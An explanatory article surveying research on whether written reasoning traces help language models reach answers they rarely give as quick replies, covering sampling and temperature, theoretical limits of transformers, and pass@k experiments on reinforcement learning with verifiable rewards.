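# Do reasoning tokens help language models explore beyond their first response, and does training reward it?

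## What reasoning tokens are and what counts as an option outside the quick response

Reasoning tokens are the text that a language model writes before its final answer. Researchers also call this text the model's chain of thought, and they call one complete passage of it a reasoning trace. A trace can run from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, describes the purpose as breaking down a request and "considering multiple approaches to generating a response". The extra text may help by letting a model find and compare options that it would almost never offer as a quick reply. Testing this hypothesis requires a careful definition of a quick reply and of what it means for an option to lie outside it.

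### Next-token probabilities, sampling and temperature

Given some text, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function known as the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each draw is called sampling, and repeating these steps produces a reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

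The T in the formula is the temperature, a number that the operator sets. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model asked for a fruit gives apple a probability of 0.90, mango 0.09 and orange 0.01. At temperature 0.5, apple rises to 0.99 and orange falls to about one in 8,000. At temperature 2, apple falls to 0.70 and orange rises to 0.07. The order never changes, and as the temperature approaches zero the program picks the most likely token every time, which engineers call greedy decoding. Raising the temperature has little effect when one option has nearly all the probability. If apple has 0.9999 and mango the rest, even temperature 2 gives mango only about 1%. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* criticizes models after preference training for this, saying that turning up the temperature no longer brings out different answers.

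Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. For example, top-p sampling with p set to 0.95 keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.95, and discards the rest.

The immediate answer distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to possible answers when it must answer without reasoning first. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can read these probabilities directly. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to do this at any point in a reasoning trace. Researchers cut the trace at that point, feed the fragment back to the model, and record the next-token probabilities of the answer choices. Supplying none of the trace gives the immediate answer distribution. For open-ended questions, researchers usually estimate the distribution by asking the same question many times and counting how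 often each answer appears.

Any particular long text is improbable, however ordinary its content. If every token in a 200-token paragraph has a probability of 0.9, the whole paragraph has a probability of less than one in a billion. An "option" therefore has to mean a group of texts with the same substance, and counting options requires deciding which replies give the same answer.

### One request, asked many times

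In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models the prompt "Name a fruit. Reply with one word only." and 95 similar prompts, eight times each. Of the 828 answers to the fruit prompt, 83% were apple. Mango made up 77% of the rest. Orange appeared 3 times, although 14% of American undergraduates named it first in a survey from around 2004.

Those figures combine models that behave differently. DeepSeek v3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while the later v3.2 did so in only 7. Parikh also left each service's reasoning setting at its default, so some answers came after hidden reasoning. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested one model's quick replies more cleanly. They asked Olmo-3-7B-SFT, a small open model from a line built to answer directly, to choose a random popular butterfly, and it answered Monarch in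 all 30 samples.

The same experiment shows how much a quick reply can depend on wording. When asked for a random number, the model answered 42 in 73% of samples. When Vo and colleagues put the request into everyday scenes, such as picking a number for a raffle ticket, 42 fell to 13% and 3 became the most common choice. Monarch remained the usual answer in everyday scenes too, at 93%. Across 4,442 such requests and four models, only about a quarter of the strongly repeated answers persisted after rewording. So rewording a request can bring an option into the quick response without any reasoning.

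Longer answers are harder to compare. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared replies to open-ended questions and found strong similarity both within one model and between models. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the baseline for this comparison was the similarity of replies to different questions. Against that baseline, two replies to the same question will look alike even when their ideas differ. One-word answers avoid this problem, but we can learn little from them about essays or plans.

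### Writing before answering

A reasoning model samples its trace token by token, just as it does the rest of its output. The software developer Armin Ronacher explains in *What Is Reasoning* (2026) that the trace is ordinary text between special tokens that mark where it starts and stops, and that software separates it from the visible answer.

Reasoning tokens change the text on which the final answer depends, but they don't change the network's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. If a model is asked to name a fruit and answers immediately, the word "quince" may have a probability close to zero. If it first writes a reasoning trace that mentions apple, persimmon and quince, it computes its next probabilities from the request and the trace together, and "quince" may then have a substantial probability. Because the trace is itself sampled, two runs on the same question can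 produce different traces and reach different answers.

In thinking mode, a model writes a reasoning trace before it answers. Some systems turn this mode off by inserting the end-of-reasoning marker before the model has written any reasoning. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used this method on the reasoning versions of Olmo 3, but they caution that it puts a model in a situation unlike its training. A reasoning model forced to reply quickly may therefore give a worse answer than a model trained to reply that way. Olmo 3 allows a comparison because it has both a "Think" version and an "Instruct" version that answers without a trace, developed from the same base model (*Olmo 3*, 2025).

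### The stages of training

Training begins with a very large body of text, and each adjustment to the model raises the probability of the token that came next in that text. This produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about senators, gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

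Post-training is everything after the base model, and its usual order is this:

1. Imitation of example answers, or supervised fine-tuning, rewards the model for giving high probability to the exact tokens of a demonstration.
2. Preference training rewards answers that people, or a model of their judgements, prefer to the alternatives.
3. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards complete attempts whose final answer passes a program's check, such as a match with a known result or a set of software tests.

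For a reasoning model, the imitation stage includes training on traces. Karouzos and colleagues report that Olmo 3 Think's imitation stage used about 2.3 million traces, all generated by two other models. During RLVR, the model then writes its own traces, and in the plain version of the method the program checks only each trace's final answer.

Laboratories order the training stages differently. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes reasoning models that received preference training last, after reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, which made this kind of reinforcement learning famous, went through two rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning, according to *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026).

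Post-training also makes quick replies less varied, which researchers call diversity collapse when the loss is large. In the open model OLMo 3.1 32B, Parikh found that the share of answers matching the most common answer across all models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after imitation training, then barely changed. Much of this rise was sharpening, which means moving probability towards answers the model already favoured. In 68% of categories, the base model already ranked the most common answer above its closest rivals.

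Reinforcement learning is also limited because it trains a model on the model's own attempts. Verma points out that it cannot strengthen an attempt the model never makes, so an unlikely answer must be sampled at least once before training can reward it.

### Three meanings of "outside"

In the fruit example, orange is improbable but possible. The models will produce it if asked often enough. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) finds the same pattern on a larger scale, in about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. For common forms and topics, the poems were often repetitive, but novel ones appeared without special prompting.

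Other answers are so improbable that no feasible number of samples will find them. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then n independent attempts contain at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n

as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, use it. An answer with s = 0.01 turns up within 100 attempts 63% of the time. A stranger's twelve-digit account number has s of roughly one in a trillion, and a million guesses leave about one chance in a million of hitting it.

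The border between these two cases depends on how many samples a study takes, which varies widely between studies. Wu and colleagues take up to 16,384 samples per question. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) counts a problem as unsolved when a model finishes eight attempts and gets them all wrong. Eight failures are weak evidence that a model can never solve a problem, because at the usual 95% confidence level they are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. After 16,384 failures, the upper limit is about 0.02%. The same caution applies to pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct, when k is small.

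Lastly, a model cannot produce some answers at all. The network alone almost never causes this. Wu and colleagues note that the softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text has one too, unless the rules of generation exclude it. Those rules exclude many texts. If "apple" has a probability of 0.97 and the operator uses top-p sampling at 0.95, "apple" is the only token left, and the model will never produce "orange", however many times it is asked. A length limit has a similar effect on answers that need a long derivation.

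Reasoning could matter most for answers that a model is unlikely to reach by repeated guessing. The product of two six-digit numbers has eleven or twelve digits, and a model that must print it at once may do badly. Writing out the partial products breaks the task into easy steps. A longer trace doesn't help the model find the account number, because neither the question nor the model's weights contain it. A low immediate probability alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a trace can help the model reach an answer.

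### Exploring inside a trace and varying between answers

Within-trace exploration means considering several distinct options inside one reasoning trace before answering. Across-sample diversity is how much the final answers differ when someone asks the same question many times. Neither implies the other. A model could consider apple, persimmon, quince and orange in every trace, conclude each time that apple suits the request best, and answer apple in all of a hundred runs. A model answering without a reasoning trace, sampled at a high temperature, might name twelve different fruits in twenty runs without ever comparing two of them.

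An unusual answer isn't evidence that a model's answers vary. In Parikh's census, Claude Fable 5 named mango in all eight runs, though few other models chose it.

Variety in answers is also different from variety in methods. An arithmetic problem has one correct answer but may have several solution methods, so a model that explores well should vary its methods and still reach the same answer. Wu and colleagues found that in some models, after RLVR, uncertainty over the next token rose on average while the final answers became more concentrated. Some of that uncertainty can come from choices of wording, so the increase does not establish that the models tried more methods. Measuring only final answers does not capture variety in methods. Karouzos and colleagues removed the reasoning traces before scoring, and they say their results concern the diversity of final answers and leave open the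 diversity of reasoning paths.

### The hypothesis as four claims

The idea that reasoning tokens let models explore beyond their first response combines four claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Reasoning can reach unlikely options. For some questions, an answer with a very low probability in the immediate answer distribution becomes likely, or at least findable, once the model has written a trace.
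2. Models do generate such options. Their traces contain several distinct possibilities, including some from outside the quick response, and are more than a long restatement of the opening idea.
3. Models weigh them fairly. A better option that appears in the trace has a real chance of becoming the answer. This fails if the answer was already fixed when the alternatives appeared.
4. Training rewards doing so. Traces that search more widely earn more reward than traces that do not, after any deduction for length.

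A model might be able to search widely but seldom do it, or it might list alternatives when they can no longer change its answer. Training might reward search on hard mathematics and discourage it on a request for dinner ideas. Companies' descriptions tend not to distinguish between what a model can do, what it does and what training rewards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its reasoning models learn through training to "try different strategies". On a problem with one right answer, those strategies may all lead to the reply the model would have given anyway.

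## Theory of how written reasoning can make unlikely answers reachable

Tree of Thoughts (2023) was an early attempt to make a language model search before it answers. A program prompts the model for several possible next steps, has it rate them, and continues from the best, returning to an earlier step when a line of reasoning fails. *ThoughtProbe* (2025) explains that sampling different tokens at each step turns one chain of reasoning into a tree, and that having more branches makes it more likely that one ends in a correct answer.

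In *Some 2025 LLM System Prompts*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asked for a similar search in a single prompt. He told Claude Opus 4.5 to brainstorm ideas, genres, periods and authors for a very short story, rate each one, select the best and then revise line by line. He thought the result was probably the most acceptable of the stories he got from three companies' models. But he gave the models different instructions and amounts of help, so we can't tell whether the brainstorming made the difference.

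*Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* (2025), also by Branwen, calls this a generate-rank-select prompt and suggests why it works. He thinks models often respond to feedback superficially because reasoning mode "doesn't kick in when it should". With one piece of short fiction, he found that a model's suggestions improved when he told it to work out why its earlier ones were bad before making more. If he is right, the model could have made the better suggestions from the start but replied too quickly to reach them.

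### The probability of an answer after reasoning

Let x be the question, z a reasoning trace and y an answer. To reach y by way of z, the model must first write z, which has probability p(z|x), and then give y, which has probability p(y|x,z). The chance of both is the product. Each run contains exactly one trace, so the different ways of reaching y never overlap and their probabilities add up:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) p(y|x,z)

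Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, build a training method on this identity. They note that p(y|x) here is a different quantity from the probability of y without thinking. They also note that the sum runs over every possible trace, so nobody can compute it and researchers have to estimate it by sampling.

The right-hand side is a weighted average, so an answer's overall probability after reasoning can't exceed its probability after the most favourable trace. Even a trace that makes the answer certain adds almost nothing to the overall probability if the model almost never writes that trace.

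If a model's quick replies already gave every line of thought the right weight, writing one out would change the result of a single run, but the average over many runs would equal the quick reply's probabilities. The hypothesis that written reasoning makes unlikely answers reachable therefore depends on the quick reply being a poor summary of what the model could work out. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) says to expect this when the direct step from question to answer is harder to model than the steps from question to reasoning and from reasoning to answer. Multiplying two six-digit numbers is such a case.

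### A worked example

Suppose answer C has a probability of 0.01 as a quick reply. When the model reasons, it takes a familiar route with probability 0.7, and C still has a probability of 0.01 at the end. With probability 0.3 it takes an unusual route, perhaps an analogy with another field, and C then has a probability of 0.6. In total, C has a probability of

0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.187

which is almost 19 times its probability as a quick reply. Nearly all of the increase comes from the unusual route.

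Asking for many quick replies would also produce C eventually. By the formula for repeated attempts, it takes 69 independent quick replies to have an even chance of seeing C, while four replies with reasoning are enough. The reasoned replies may still use more tokens in total. If a quick reply takes 10 tokens and a reasoned one takes 1,000, the 69 quick replies use 690 tokens and the four reasoned ones use about 4,000. In that case, quick replies are more efficient when a program can check each answer. When a user sees a single answer and can't check it, the chance of getting C in one reply matters instead, and it is 1% without reasoning and 19% with it.

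*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) defines two probabilities for tracking such a change through a trace. If C is the correct answer, the "commitment" at any point is the chance that the model would give C if it were stopped there and asked to answer. The "verdict" is the chance that it will give C if it reasons to the end. In the example, the commitment starts at 0.01 and the verdict at 0.187. Once the model has taken a route, the verdict moves to 0.6 or 0.01, but averaged over the routes it might take, the verdict is still 0.187. The average commitment can change as the model reasons. Here it tends to rise towards the verdict, so further reasoning is worthwhile.

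Reasoning can also lower accuracy, because making unlikely answers reachable helps only on questions where some of them are good. Suppose the correct answer is instead the familiar one, A, which has a probability of 0.8 as a quick reply, 0.8 after the familiar route and 0.3 after the unusual one. Reasoning would then cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 65%.

### Listing the obvious answers

A trace can also help C by removing its competitors. Imagine a question with seven possible answers. As quick replies, A has a probability of 0.80, B has 0.15, and C and four other unusual answers have 0.01 each. If the model writes down A and B, rules them out and divides the remaining probability in the same proportions as before, C rises to

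0.01 / (1 − 0.80 − 0.15) = 0.20

A list has much the same effect without an explicit ban, provided its items differ. Three independent quick replies include C about 3% of the time, because most replies are A. A list of three different answers must contain at least one of the five unusual ones. C is as likely as any of the other four, so it appears in at least 20% of such lists.

Real models may not follow this arithmetic. A model recomputes its probabilities once A and B are in the text, and their presence may make similar answers more likely. The model may also ignore the instruction to exclude them. In *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, Branwen proposes ways to measure this. In one, a program repeatedly asks for a story, each time adding a one-line summary of the last story and asking for something unlike any of them. Another gives the model a rough estimation problem, such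 as the number of piano tuners in Chicago, along with the most natural method of estimating, and asks for a different method.

### Choosing from the list

Getting C onto the list is only half of the job. Let g be the probability that C appears among the options in the trace, and s the probability that the model then chooses it. Ignoring the runs in which the model answers C without having listed it,

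P(answer is C) ≈ g × s

In the worked example, if the unusual route is the one that brings up C, g is 0.3 and s is 0.6. Suppose a better brainstorming prompt raises g to 0.9, but the model picks from its list with the same preferences as in a quick reply and chooses C only 1% of the time when C is listed. The product is 0.009, so C is no more likely than it was as a quick reply. Someone who found C in nine out of ten traces might conclude that the model searches widely, although its answers would be the same as before.

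Some users report this problem. In *The Divergence Loop*, the blogger kaigani describes getting story premises from Gemma, Google's family of small open models. Gemma kept choosing the same default ideas, even though it could suggest others, and kaigani concluded that it was "better at suggesting options than choosing them". *Method Iteration*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a different complaint, that prompts asking for ten responses, a critique and a winner "polish; they don't rethink". If the ten responses are all versions of one idea, g is low and a better judge can't help. The post suggests first asking for a method of thinking, then improving that method. Both accounts are anecdotes, and neither counts how often the failure occurs.

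There is some reason to hope that s can be high, because judging an idea is often easier than having it. Branwen's essay *LLM Daydreaming* relies on this "generator-verifier gap", giving the example that laughing at a pun is easier than making one. The essay proposes a background process that takes two random concepts from a store and prompts a model for non-obvious links between them. A second prompt scores each result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The best results go into the store, where they can be combined with other concepts. Branwen wrote the essay to explain why language models had made no breakthroughs, a premise that is now out of date, but the proposal doesn't depend on it.

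Daydreaming differs from ordinary reasoning in where its starting points come from. In the identity above, the weights p(z|x) are the model's own habits, so a route that it would hardly ever take contributes hardly anything. Drawing concepts at random overrides those habits. (Power sampling, which favours traces that the model rates as probable overall, also changes the weights, but towards routes that were already likely.)

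The drawback is a very low success rate. Branwen estimates, based loosely on human thought, that the extra computation could be up to 20 times the normal amount. The critic would also have to be very accurate. If one idea in 1,000 is valuable, and the critic accepts 90% of the valuable ideas and 1% of the worthless ones, only about 8% of the ideas it accepts will be valuable.

The software engineer Sean Goedecke tried to build such a loop and had trouble with an earlier step. He filled the model's context with snippets of poetry, prose and facts, hoping they would influence its ideas, but the models he tried responded the same way with or without them. He also found it surprisingly hard to get the model to supply varied facts to combine. He suspects that post-training has taught models to ignore text that seems irrelevant to the question, but says his prompts may have been at fault. The proposal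 calls for drawing the concepts from a database, so the model wouldn't have to supply them, but it might still ignore them.

### Steps that one pass cannot take

Some answers are unlikely as quick replies because the model can't compute them in the steps available before it replies. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, has a fixed number of layers and passes information through them once to produce each token. A longer question gives it more to process at each layer but no more layers, so the number of sequential steps per token stays the same.

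Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what theorists have proved about this limit. The proofs compare transformers with circuits of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and when the number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. A transformer that answers at once stays inside this class if the precision of its arithmetic grows only with the logarithm of the input length. For an input of length n, reasoning tokens change the picture as follows:

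| Reasoning tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | All problems solvable in linear time, and none that need more than quadratic time |
| Up to a power of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last two rows apply to an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens. Theorists haven't proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of polynomial-time problems, though most believe it. The results also concern what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may never find that setting.

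According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), reasoning tokens help because writing down an intermediate result resets its depth to zero, so the model can read it as new input and use all of its layers again. One of the paper's examples amounts to tracking five cups through a long series of shuffles. Under a standard assumption about circuits, a fixed-depth transformer can't do this in one pass for series of every length. With reasoning tokens, it can write down the arrangement after each shuffle and work through the series one easy step at a time. *State over Tokens* (2025) similarly describes reasoning tokens as carrying state from one pass to the next, but notes that their meaning as English text may not match the computation they support.

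Experiments fit the theory well. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on tasks such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, with 500 examples at each size. Without reasoning, accuracy quickly fell to chance as the problems grew. Accuracy was nearly perfect at every reasoning setting, and the number of tokens grew roughly in line with problem size.

The comparison with repeated quick replies also depends on whether someone can recognise C, as the figure of 69 assumed. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where guessing quickly produces the right answer but gives no sign that it is right. A graph consists of two separate paths of length L with shuffled labels, and the model must say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as a given start. The paper treats reasoning as a series of lookups, each of which reveals the neighbours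 of one point. A procedure can always answer correctly with L − 1 lookups, but with (L − 2)/2 or fewer, its chance of being right is exactly one half. For paths of length 100, this means that 99 lookups are enough and 49 are no better than a coin toss. Taking a majority vote over independent 49-lookup attempts does not improve the odds, however many attempts are made.

Exploration helps more directly in their second kind of graph. This graph is a series of junctions, each connected to the next by a short path and one twice as long, with nothing to mark which is which. With about 100 junctions, any procedure limited to looking up 1.2 times as many points as the shortest route contains succeeds at most 55% of the time. When the limit is 2.4 times as many, some procedure succeeds at least 86% of the time. Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that their reasons for treating reasoning as lookups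 are only heuristic. But they found the same pattern in small transformers trained for the task and in a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, where shortening each trace slightly could require a large increase in the number of traces.

These results are strong evidence that reasoning can reach answers the model would be very unlikely to give in a quick response. They are weaker evidence for exploration, because many serial problems don't require any. The model tracking the cups works through the arrangements in order without considering alternatives, so its answer might go from nearly impossible to nearly certain without any search.

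### Reasons to expect little exploration

Most theoretical objections start from the fact that the same model produces both the trace and the quick reply. If post-training has taught the model to favour one way of answering, it may favour one way of reasoning too. The sum over traces would then have only one non-negligible term. *Generative AI mode collapse* adds that a loss of variety makes sampling several traces less useful.

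A related worry is that the first few tokens of a trace settle the rest. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) calls this hypothesis lock-in. In its mathematical model, the system draws an initial guess and then generates reasoning that depends on it. Text that supports the guess is more probable than text that contradicts it, so confidence grows as the trace gets longer. The proof also assumes that whether the answer is correct depends only on the initial guess. If the guess follows the same probabilities as a quick reply, C stays at 0.01 however long the trace becomes.

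This result follows directly from the assumption, and Hiremath and Hiremath say that real models can revise a guess partway through. Their experiment gives the theory little support. On only 47 trick questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, fell from 73% with about 128 reasoning tokens to 65% with about 512. Their confidence figures are also inconsistent. They report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. By their definitions, the calibration error must be at least 0.25, but they report errors between 0.015 and 0.104.

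In two small reasoning models, *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) found that the first token of a reasoning step largely determined what kind of step followed. This could help or hinder exploration, but it suggests that one unusual token may be enough to put the model on an unusual route. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that models often settle on an answer well before the trace ends, though this doesn't show how many options came up before that.

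The most formal objection is a theorem about single steps. Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026), in *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, imagine a model at a decision point with B valid options. They define an ideal explorer as one that gives each option a probability of 1/B, and they measure how far the model is from this ideal with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ_i (1/B) log( (1/B) / p_i )

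Here p_i is the model's probability of choosing option i. D is zero when all the options are equally likely, and it grows without limit as any p_i approaches zero. With four options, a model that gives the top option 0.97 and the others 0.01 each has a divergence of 2.1. If the top option has 0.9997 and the others 0.0001 each, the divergence is 5.5. According to the theorem, D grows roughly as ((B − 1)/B) log κ as the model's certainty κ increases. Zou and colleagues call this the exploration deficiency of chain of thought.

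Zou and colleagues contrast written reasoning with latent chain of thought, in which a model feeds its internal vectors back into itself without turning them into words. Such a vector can represent several routes at once. In earlier work they cite on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, latent reasoning scored 97.0% on logic puzzles that require planning. Written reasoning scored 77.5%, hardly better than the 76.7% for no reasoning. On school arithmetic, written reasoning scored higher, with 42.9% against 34.1% for latent reasoning. Zou and colleagues attribute the arithmetic result to the choice of a definite token at each step, which discards small errors that would otherwise build up.

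The theorem assumes most of what it concludes. Zou and colleagues draw the model's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of probabilities, with a large concentration κ. If the four options have equal parameters, a large κ pushes each probability towards 0.25, so the proof also assumes that one option holds nearly all of the weight. They justify this by saying that models learn written reasoning by copying fixed chains, which describes the GPT-2 experiments but not reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own traces.

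Zou and colleagues also restrict the theorem to a single chain, excluding methods that sample several. Even within one chain, small chances of departing from the most likely option accumulate. If a model has a 3% chance of doing so at each of 50 independent decisions, it has a 78% chance of doing so at least once.

More seriously, the divergence measures how unpredictable one step is, and a chain can explore even when every step is predictable. Depth-first search, a standard procedure for exploring a maze, follows one passage to its end, backs up to the last junction and tries the next passage. A model that carried it out perfectly would assign probability 1 to each correct step. Its divergence from the ideal explorer would be infinite at every junction, yet it would visit every passage it could reach. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained their small transformers on written records of such searches,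 including the dead ends, among other kinds of reasoning.

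## Repeated-sampling experiments on which solutions become reachable

Only experiments can show how often reasoning lets real models reach answers they would miss by guessing repeatedly. Researchers give a model the same problem many times and record whether any attempt succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

### Why pass@k curves cross

If a model solves problem i with probability s_i on each attempt, averaging the formula for repeated attempts over N problems gives

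pass@k = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − (1 − s_i)^k]

Suppose a test has two problems. A base model solves them with probabilities 0.3 and 0.02, and after RLVR the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 128 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate as the base model on a single attempt. The base model overtakes it at seven attempts because it still occasionally solves the second problem.

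A crossing like this shows that some solution has become rarer, but not that it has become impossible. If the trained model solved the second problem with probability 0.001, its average pass@128 over the two problems would still be only 0.56, but its average pass@4096 would be 0.99.

Drawing exactly k attempts per problem gives a noisy estimate, so researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the correct attempts c, and compute the share of all k-sized subsets that contain at least one correct attempt:

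1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If 2 of 16 attempts are correct, the estimated pass@8 is 0.77. When k equals the number of attempts, n, the estimate for each problem can only be 0 or 1, so chance affects the right-hand end of a pass@k curve most.

Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. The answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that appears in most of these studies, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one 64% of the time. Luck matters less in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

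### One reasoned answer against many quick ones

The most direct test of the hypothesis would compare one reasoned answer with many immediate ones. Bi, Bellos and colleagues (2025) came fairly close in *When to Think and When to Look*. They tested five models that accept images, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on MMMU, a set of exam-style questions about pictures and diagrams in 30 subjects. They ran each model with and without thinking mode and sampled ten answers per question, calling extra samples "breadth" and thinking mode "depth".

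Thinking mode gave higher overall accuracy for every model and at every number of samples from one to ten, and smaller models gained most. Accuracy also rose with more samples, steeply up to about the sixth. In literature, history, art, music and some of the social sciences, however, the larger models often did as well or better without thinking mode, even at pass@10. Bi and colleagues suggest that these questions depend on recognition and recall, so longer reasoning mostly adds noise. On one question, the 32-billion-parameter model failed all ten times in thinking mode but answered correctly in a single token without it.

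This comparison matched the number of attempts but let thinking mode use more tokens. For the smaller models, thinking mode roughly doubled the typical response length, even on easy questions. Most MMMU questions are multiple-choice, and random guessing among four options has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. A high pass@10 is therefore weak evidence that a model could work out the answer.

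In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) compared a model's performance with and without reasoning at matched token budgets. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. In one condition, the model reasoned normally. In the other, they filled in its reasoning block with one sentence saying that it had finished thinking, so it went straight to its solution.

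When token budgets were not matched, normal reasoning was more accurate than the condition without thinking on a single attempt in mathematics and programming. The gap narrowed as k rose and disappeared at the largest k (between 16 and 64, depending on the test). Normal reasoning used 2.0 to 5.1 times as many tokens. In formal theorem proving, where a program checks each proof, the two conditions were already about level at one attempt.

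When Ma and colleagues matched the token budgets, suppressing the thinking usually gave better results. With about 700 tokens per attempt, the model solved 51.3% of the problems from AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, without thinking and 28.9% with normal reasoning. With about 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning did better with one attempt but worse with two or more. The smallest budgets put normal reasoning at a disadvantage, because the program cut off the trace at the limit and made the model give a final answer.

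The experiment compares long reasoning with short reasoning, because the model still wrote a step-by-step solution before the final answer when its thinking block was filled in. It doesn't sample from the immediate answer distribution, so the results don't show that quick guesses work better. Ma and colleagues also measured the spread of final answers and found no consistent difference between the conditions, so more varied answers don't explain why the condition without thinking did better.

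*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) reports a similar advantage for several shorter chains. With a total budget of 16,000 tokens, running separate chains in parallel gave about 22% more accuracy than extending one chain by telling the model to wait and think more. On Mirtaheri and colleagues' graph problems, by contrast, making each trace slightly too short could require a huge number of extra attempts. Both findings can hold if most competition problems need only a moderately long trace, because once a trace is long enough to contain the solution, starting a new one may help more than extending it.

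### Does RLVR add solutions that the base model lacked?

Most repeated-sampling research asks whether RLVR makes new solutions reachable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, set off much of this debate by comparing models before and after RLVR in three areas:

- In mathematics, they started from Llama 3.1 8B, four Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and six sets of problems ranging from school arithmetic (GSM8K) to AIME 2024.
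- In programming, they used two models that had already had some post-training, and tested them mainly on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent coding problems.
- For problems with images, they used Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two sets of visual mathematics questions.

The base models and the RLVR-trained models in this study both write out worked solutions, so comparing them shows what RLVR adds but not what reasoning tokens add.

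Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 attempts per math problem at a temperature of 0.6, giving the base and trained models the same prompt without worked examples. The trained models were ahead when allowed only a few attempts, but the base models overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Results for code and images followed the same pattern.

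The coverage gap grew with training. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem, and tested it on 821 competition problems:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Their broader claim, that base models consistently score higher than trained models at large k, has exceptions in their own data. They compared six RLVR algorithms. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, all six trained models scored slightly above the base model's pass@256 of 96.2%. When scores are this close to 100%, the ranking depends on only a few problems.

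Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved at least once. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Among about 50 coding problems, the trained model missed four that the base model solved and solved one that the base model missed.

To check whether the base models were just guessing, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 24 of 25 such problems by valid reasoning at least once, and the trained model solved 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model did so for five of six problems, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. Guessing therefore explains little of the base model's success on GSM8K, although the AIME sample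 is very small.

The filtering step before the AIME check is the closest the study comes to testing reasoning tokens. Yue and colleagues first had the base model answer the 30 problems many times without reasoning. They removed 12 problems that it sometimes answered correctly, but in fewer than 5% of samples. That left 18 problems that it had either never answered correctly or answered correctly at least 5% of the time. The seven hard problems that the base model later solved by reasoning were all among these 18. Since it rarely solved those seven even with reasoning, it probably never answered them correctly without it. If so, written reasoning reached answers that repeated direct answering missed, though Yue and colleagues don't report how many direct answers they sampled.

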